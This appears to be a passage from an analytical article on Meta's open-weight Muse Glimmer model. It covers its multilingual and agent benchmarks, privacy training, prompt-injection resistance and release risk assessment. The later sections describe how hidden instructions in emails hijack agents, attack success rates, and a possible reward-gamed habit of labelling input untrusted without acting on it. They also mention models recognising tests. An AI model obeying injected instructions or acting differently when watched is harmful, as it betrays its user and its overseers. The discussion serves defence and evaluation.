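| WMT24++, into English | 55 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 55.7 |
| WMT24++, out of English | 55 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| FLORES+, into English | 212 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| FLORES+, out of English | 212 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| BOUQuET, into English | 274 | 41.4 | 44.0 | 41.1 |
| BOUQuET, out of English | 274 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 29.7 |

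Gemma leads in every row, usually by one or two points. All three models do worse when writing another language than when translating it into English. Their scores are also lower on BOUQuET, which covers twice as many language varieties as Meta lists as supported.

Gemma also leads on Belebele, a reading comprehension test with multiple-choice questions about short passages in 122 language varieties. It answers 88.6 percent correctly, compared with 87.8 percent for Muse Glimmer and 86.1 percent for Qwen.

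On MMLU-ProX, which has almost 12,000 questions in each of 29 languages, Gemma scores 82.5, Qwen 80.5 and Muse Glimmer 80.1. Qwen uses about 1.8 times as many tokens per answer as Muse Glimmer. A low score in Wolof, which is spoken mainly in Senegal and is in neither support tier, pulls down Muse Glimmer's average. Without Wolof, the averages are 83.0 for Gemma, 81.5 for Muse Glimmer and 81.1 for Qwen. The two sets of averages imply Wolof scores of about 41 for Muse Glimmer, 68 for Gemma and 64 for Qwen. Rounding could shift these estimates by about three points, which is far less than Muse Glimmer's gap to the other two models.

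The team points out that, with Wolof excluded, Muse Glimmer's score drops the least outside English. It averages 2.6 points lower in other languages than in English, compared with 3.7 for Gemma and 5.2 for Qwen. The drop is smaller partly because Muse Glimmer's English score is lower to begin with. The published averages imply that it is about 84, compared with about 87 for Gemma and 86 for Qwen.

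### Puzzles in unfamiliar languages

Linguini tests reasoning about language instead of knowledge of particular languages. Its 894 questions are grouped into 160 problems from the International Linguistic Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each problem gives a few examples in a language the model has probably never seen. The model has to work out the rules from them and apply them, for instance to translate new sentences or convert numbers written as words into digits.

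| Way of counting | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problems solved | 8.8% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Single questions answered | 17.9% | 18.8% | 14.4% |

Meta's main results table counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every question in it correctly. Muse Glimmer is well ahead of Gemma on this measure, but Gemma answers slightly more individual questions correctly. The order can reverse because the measure depends on how correct answers are spread across problems. Suppose two problems have five questions each. A model that answers all five correctly in one problem and none in the other solves one problem. A model that answers three correctly in each has six correct answers instead of five, but solves neither problem.

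Neither lead is secure. Muse Glimmer solved 14 whole problems and Gemma solved six, but that gap is slightly less than twice its standard error. The gap on single questions is even smaller. At low and medium reasoning strength, Muse Glimmer solved only seven problems.

### Acting as an agent in ten languages

Meta tested agent skills with a multilingual version of GAIA2, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues translated the benchmark's tasks into ten languages in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026). Caciolai and several other authors are also listed as contributors to Muse Glimmer. The tasks cover four abilities: finding information (search), carrying out instructions (execution), reacting to changes (adaptability) and noticing when a request is unclear (ambiguity).

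The user's request and the contents of the apps are both in the test language. The researchers had Gemma4-31B translate the emails, calendars and other app data first. They then built a table of recurring names and terms, so that a meeting mentioned in the request has the same title in the calendar. When they repeated the translation with Qwen, they found no evidence that using Gemma as the translator had given it an advantage in the test.

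The table shows Meta's results. A score is the percentage of tasks a model completes in one attempt, averaged over three runs.

| Language | Muse Glimmer, medium | Muse Glimmer, high | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 73.7 | 56.6 | 43.2 |
| German | 63.2 | 65.9 | 42.9 | 38.8 |
| Spanish | 63.9 | 65.0 | 50.4 | 39.5 |
| Portuguese | 64.6 | 64.9 | 48.3 | 40.8 |
| French | 63.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
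| Indonesian | 62.0 | 62.1 | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Italian | 60.7 | 61.8 | 46.6 | 39.7 |
| Turkish | 60.1 | 60.1 | 44.6 | 36.5 |
| Chinese | 56.5 | 56.4 | 43.7 | 34.1 |
| Hindi | 59.7 | 53.6 | 38.9 | 32.5 |
| Japanese | 53.0 | 50.0 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| **Average without English** | **60.7** | **60.4** | **45.0** | **37.5** |

Muse Glimmer leads in all ten languages, and even its Japanese score is higher than Gemma's English score. With 640 tasks per language, chance cannot explain leads this large. At high reasoning strength, Muse Glimmer scores on average 13.3 points lower in other languages than in English, a larger drop than Qwen's (11.6) or Gemma's (5.7). As a share of the English score, its drop is 18 percent, between Gemma's 13 percent and Qwen's 20 percent.

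#### The English baseline

Muse Glimmer's English score of 73.7 is far above its 43.3 on the main GAIA2 test. The main test has an extra category, about time, but it is too small a part of the score to explain the gap. The judge is also an unlikely cause, because both tests use gpt-oss-120b, and Caciolai and colleagues found that adapting the judge's instructions for other languages hardly affected its verdicts in English. That leaves differences in the harness, the model settings or the rest of the grading procedure as possible causes. Meta does not describe the harness it used for the multilingual runs.

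The test setup can change the English results considerably. In the paper, Gemma completed about 47.6 percent of the English tasks and Qwen 43.2 percent, averaged over the four abilities. In Meta's later runs, Gemma scored 43.2 percent and Qwen 56.6 percent, putting Qwen ahead. The 13-point difference between Qwen's two scores is almost as large as Muse Glimmer's average lead over Qwen in the ten languages. The paper did not include Muse Glimmer, so there is no second set of results to confirm that lead.

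#### Why more reasoning hurts in Hindi and Japanese

Raising the reasoning strength from medium to high lowers the Hindi score by 6.1 points and the Japanese score by 3.0. The team attributes both drops almost entirely to search tasks, where the scores fall from 81.8 to 69.9 in Hindi and from 77.8 to 68.5 in Japanese. But search is one of four equally weighted abilities, so it accounts for about 2.3 of the 3.0 points lost in Japanese and only about 3.0 of the 6.1 lost in Hindi. The rest of the Hindi drop must come from lower scores on the other abilities.

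The model may be running out of context, since longer reasoning would fill its window sooner. When Caciolai and colleagues gave open-weight models a window of 131,000 tokens, about the same as Muse Glimmer's, up to 44 percent of Hindi runs, 34 percent of Japanese runs and 20 percent of Chinese runs reached the limit. Muse Glimmer's losses are also largest in Hindi and smaller in Japanese, with almost no change in Chinese. Meta has not published how many of Muse Glimmer's runs were cut off, so this explanation is a guess.

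#### What goes wrong in other languages

Some of the drop from English comes from the test. Caciolai and colleagues examined failures by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed 55 percent of its drop to the model, 35 percent to faulty translations and 10 percent to the grader. In one faulty task, the user asks about events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translate "titles" as job titles. If the same shares applied to Muse Glimmer, about 7 of the 13 points it lost would be due to its own mistakes.

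Other failures come from differences between languages. In one English task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" but has two such contacts. Because "contact" is singular, the agent should ask which one the user means. Nouns in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to show whether they are singular or plural, and in those languages Claude often deleted both contacts.

Names written in different scripts also cause errors. A Hindi speaker might ask for a meeting with प्रिया, while the address book lists her as "Priya". Claude sometimes searched for only one spelling of a name, even when its reasoning mentioned both. The researchers estimate that such mistakes lowered its scores in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese by about two points.

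#### Languages without an agent test

All ten languages have large amounts of text available for training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes them all as strong-tier languages, but its list of that tier omits Chinese and Japanese. No language listed only in the usable tier has an agent test.

The translation scores can't fill this gap. The team calls translation quality "a poor predictor of agentic readiness", and Gemma, for example, leads in translation but comes last in the agent test. A Hausa speaker can expect usable translations from Muse Glimmer, but Meta has published no evidence that the model can manage a calendar in Hausa. The multilingual tests also used only text, so it is unknown how well the model reads a screenshot or a scanned invoice in another language.

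## Privacy, prompt injection and risk assessment

A personal agent holds private data, reads text from strangers and can act on its own. Marta's agent has access to her mailbox, where anyone can write to her, and it can send messages and change her calendar, so a mistake can do harm before she notices it.

When Muse Glimmer runs on a home computer, no provider monitors it for misuse or can withdraw a faulty version. The model's safety depends on what Meta trained into the weights and on any safeguards the user or the harness developer adds.

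Hugging Face recommends the model for "privacy-aware applications" such as personal assistants, but private details can still leave the machine in anything the agent sends, even a web search.

### Training the model to share the right things

Meta based its privacy training on contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. As *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises the theory, privacy means that information flows in a way that suits people's roles, the purpose and the norms of the situation. The theory doesn't divide information into public and private.

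Suppose Marta has a hospital appointment on Tuesday and asks her agent to move the budget meeting with Priya, the theatre's accountant. Later she asks it to write a claim to her health insurer.

| Information in Marta's files | Email to Priya | Claim to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| She is free on Wednesday at three | Needed | Improper |
| She was at the hospital on Tuesday | Improper | Needed |
| The theatre is over budget | Proper | Improper |

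A rule against sharing medical information would protect Marta in the email but make the claim impossible, so the model has to judge each case by who is sharing what with whom, and why.

Muse Spark wrote the training examples, using the simulated people and apps from Meta's synthetic data. Meta gave Muse Spark instructions about sharing information, then removed them from the recordings before training Muse Glimmer. One instruction might have been to tell each person only what the task requires. Muse Spark would then write to Priya, "Marta can't make Tuesday. Would Wednesday at three work?" Muse Glimmer would be trained on Marta's request, her files and this email, but not the instruction, so it would learn to write such emails without being told to.

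Muse Spark didn't always follow the instructions, so Meta discarded examples that included unnecessary information, left out something necessary or failed to complete the task. An email would fail this check if it mentioned the hospital or cancelled Tuesday without suggesting Wednesday.

During reinforcement learning, Meta penalised oversharing and rewarded the model for passing on necessary information. With the penalty alone, the model could have scored well by saying almost nothing. The balance between penalty and reward affects how cautious the model becomes, but Meta has not published it.

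### CIMemories and the cost of caution

The CIMemories benchmark measures both kinds of mistake. Each of its invented users has more than 100 recorded facts about health, money, relationships and other matters. The model writes on their behalf in 2,500 situations, such as messaging a doctor. In one example from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a user applies for a bank loan, and sharing their medical history would be improper.

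Meta tested all three models four times, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging which facts they revealed.

| Model | Improper disclosure | Needed information shared |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.4% | 66.9% |

A model would score zero in both columns if it revealed nothing and 100 in both if it revealed everything. Muse Glimmer is clearly better than Qwen, as it improperly discloses half as much and shares almost as much of the needed information. The comparison with Gemma is a trade-off, since Muse Glimmer shares 11.8 points more of what it should share but also 14.3 points more of what it should withhold.

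If a message had as many facts to share as to withhold, and a leak did as much harm as an omission, Gemma would do slightly better. But leaks of private data are usually worse than omissions, because Marta can send a missing detail in a second email but can't take back something Priya has already read.

Four of the seven researchers who created CIMemories are also core contributors to Muse Glimmer, and both the benchmark and the model's training are based on contextual integrity. This overlap may have helped Muse Glimmer on the benchmark, although Gemma still disclosed less.

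The disclosure rate counts facts, not messages, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of Marta's emails would leak something. But leaks can add up over time. *It Takes Two* (2026) tracked the share of facts that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had improperly disclosed at least once. The share grew with every batch of tasks and reached about 26 percent after 48 tasks, a number that an assistant in daily use would pass quickly. The paper's training method kept the share below 5 percent, which suggests that much lower rates are possible.

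### PrivacyLens and reasoning strength

PrivacyLens tests only the last step of an agent's work. In each of its 493 cases, the tool calls have already happened and the model writes the final email, post or message. A judge checks whether the text reveals any of the private items in the case and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 3. The leakage rate covers only answers rated 2 or higher, so a model can't improve its score by writing useless messages.

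| Test | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens, leakage | 59.6% | 53.0% | 49.2% | 59.6% |
| CIMemories, improper disclosure | 33.4% | 31.1% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| CIMemories, needed information shared | 66.4% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% |

At high strength, the default, about half of the helpful answers leaked private information. The test is strict because revealing a single private item counts as a leak. If a case had three such items and the model revealed each independently with a probability of 20 percent, it would leak at least one 49 percent of the time. Meta gives no PrivacyLens scores for Gemma or Qwen, so it is unclear whether Muse Glimmer's rate is good for its size.

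The jump at xhigh is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Longer reasoning might bring more details from the user's files into the message, but improper disclosure on CIMemories falls slightly at the same setting. The xhigh figure is also identical to the low-strength figure, possibly because of a copying error. Meta doesn't comment on it. On these results, high is the safest setting for private correspondence.

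### Training against hidden instructions

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, to make it act against its user. The harness puts Marta's request and the emails from her mailbox into the same text, so the model has to learn which parts have authority. Meta trained Muse Glimmer to follow a "principal hierarchy", a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

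Muse Spark again supplied the examples. Meta kept those in which the agent ignored the hostile text and still finished the user's task. It discarded those in which the agent obeyed the attacker, refused a legitimate request or left the task unfinished. During reinforcement learning, a fixed rule penalised every attempt in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. Meta also rewarded the model for completing the task and for noting in its reasoning that the material was untrusted. With that last reward, the model could learn to call material untrusted without treating it that way.

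The sample training record in *Muse Glimmer 30B* surrounds the output of an outside tool with a security notice and markers that label it as untrusted. If a harness inserts emails without such labels, the model loses a cue it had in training. Meta has not published a comparison of results with and without the labels.

### How often attacks succeed

Meta measured resistance to prompt injection with Siren AgentDojo, which combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones to make 949 scenarios. The tasks involve banking, travel, office work and online shopping. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the attacker and can revise its attack until it succeeds or reaches six rounds. Fixed rules determine whether the attack succeeded and whether the user's task was completed.

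| Model | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 28.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 25.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3% | 92.7% |

Muse Glimmer resists attacks clearly better than Qwen. Its gap to Gemma is only 1.4 times the standard error, which is too small to rank the two. More reasoning barely helps, as the attack success rate stays between 27.8 and 29.9 percent at all four reasoning strengths.

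Muse Glimmer's task completion and attack success rates add up to 122.6 percent. If the two rates come from the same runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 22.6 percent of scenarios. In about four-fifths of the successful attacks, the user would then have received the finished work and might have had no reason to suspect an attack.

#### What the rate means for an always-on assistant

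An ordinary scammer can't keep revising a message until it works on Marta's agent, so the test does not predict that 28 percent of hostile emails would succeed. Reflection AI, which develops a competing open-weight model called Beam, tested Muse Glimmer with a single fixed attack in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The attack succeeded in 3.0 percent of cases on one benchmark and 17.0 percent on another. When Reflection added a defensive system prompt, the rates fell to 0.0 and 0.5 percent.

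Because anyone can download Muse Glimmer, a determined attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as they like, with no provider to notice. Meta's test is the better guide to the risk from such an attacker, though it may be too optimistic.

An always-on assistant also gives attackers many chances. If it read 100 outside messages and web pages a day, and one in 1,000 contained an attack, it would meet about 36 attacks a year. About ten would work at a success rate of 28.4 percent, and about one at 3 percent. The attack frequency is invented for illustration, but even a low success rate matters when an agent can transfer money or send files.

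### Meta's release assessment

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system.

The rules apply to models that Meta classes as "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in one of these areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, or if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations. Meta places Muse Glimmer outside this class because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. By a rough estimate, its pre-training also took only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3 percent of the threshold, not counting the teacher's training.

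Meta assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three areas. This is the lowest of three levels, below "high" and "critical". A model with this rating could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios in the framework, so Meta can release it broadly without special safeguards against them.

Only the chemical and biological rating comes from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta's model card on Hugging Face lists six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Muse Glimmer beat Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B on two, and Gemma led on the other four. Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, scored 1.7 to 17.4 points higher than Muse Glimmer on all six. Meta also ran tests on the practical obstacles that usually stop attackers and reached the same rating.

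*Muse Glimmer 30B* also mentions cyber and loss-of-control assessments, but the model card marks both ratings as "inferred". Meta gave Muse Glimmer the same ratings as Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker.

### How far the inference holds

The argument is somewhat persuasive. If a stronger model can't substantially help with a major cyberattack, a weaker one trained to imitate it probably can't either. Artificial Analysis also found a clear gap in general ability between the two.

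But Muse Spark 1.0 was closed, whereas anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer to remove its refusals or strengthen a particular skill. Under its framework, Meta assesses closed models against attackers who can only send requests. For open-weight releases, it also considers attackers who retrain the model, and it commits to training the model in the relevant skills to estimate how dangerous it could become. A closed model's rating therefore need not account for the risks of retraining.

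The framework binds Meta only for Frontier AI, so Meta did not break its rules by skipping these tests. But the reason for the rules applies to any open model, and the initial cyber check is modest enough that Meta could have run it on Muse Glimmer before and after retraining. The check consists of simple hacking exercises, and a model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75 percent in every category when given ten attempts at each exercise.

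The inference is weaker for loss of control, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, because a less capable model is not necessarily more honest. The framework covers whether a model deceives people and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Muse Glimmer may have inherited Muse Spark's tendency to recognise tests, but Meta has not published an evaluation of this.

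*Privacy Collapse* found that harmless-looking fine-tuning can also unintentionally make a model worse at judging what to share. In one example, a model fine-tuned to be helpful brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company should therefore repeat the privacy tests after adapting Muse Glimmer to its own tools.

#### Meta's comparison with public models

Meta concludes that releasing Muse Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats" because its abilities are roughly in line with those of other models its size and below those of larger open models. This is a good argument, though a limited one. A criminal could already run Qwen3.6-27B on the same computer, and that model does better on command-line tasks, so keeping Muse Glimmer closed would have done very little to limit what they could do.

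However, Meta supports the comparison with chemical and biological scores but gives no scores for hacking. If every developer measures its model against the last release, the accepted level of risk can also rise step by step. The comparison is also irrelevant to accidents, because if Marta's agent leaks her medical history, she is harmed even if another model might have done the same.

The low ratings are plausible for a model of this size, but those for cyberattacks and loss of control are based on argument rather than measurement. Reflection's prompt-injection test is one of the few independent safety results for Muse Glimmer, and it comes from a competitor. Reflection commissioned the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular to test its own model before release, while Meta names no outside safety tester for Muse Glimmer. Meta trained the model to refuse harmful requests and tracked its progress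 on content-safety tests, but has not published the scores.

### Safeguards around the model

Meta recommends that developers add guardrails, such as asking a person to confirm irreversible actions, and run safety tests for their own applications. *Muse Glimmer 30B* refers to a "lightweight inference-time safety mechanism" but doesn't describe it, and Meta's list of released files doesn't include one.

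Meta's cloud-based personal agent, Muse, has safeguards that Muse Glimmer lacks on its own. According to *nanoMuse* (2026), which describes an open-source personal agent and examines Meta's, a separate program called Sentinel must approve every action in a connected service and all outgoing network traffic. The agent never sees the passwords it uses to fill in web forms, and the user must approve the exact amount of any purchase made with a stored card. These safeguards still work if an attacker fools the model.

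A local harness can apply the same principle on a smaller scale. It could let the agent read mail and write drafts freely, but hold every outgoing message, deletion and payment until the user approves it. Marta would then see any mention of the hospital in a draft before it reached Priya. The agent would have to wait for her, though, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Limiting the agent's access helps without requiring constant attention. For example, the agent couldn't empty Marta's bank account if it had no access to it.

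Developers can also add LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source tool for detecting prompt injection, which screens incoming text and checks the model's written reasoning. The defensive prompt in Reflection's test needs no extra software, but Reflection tried it only against a fixed attack.
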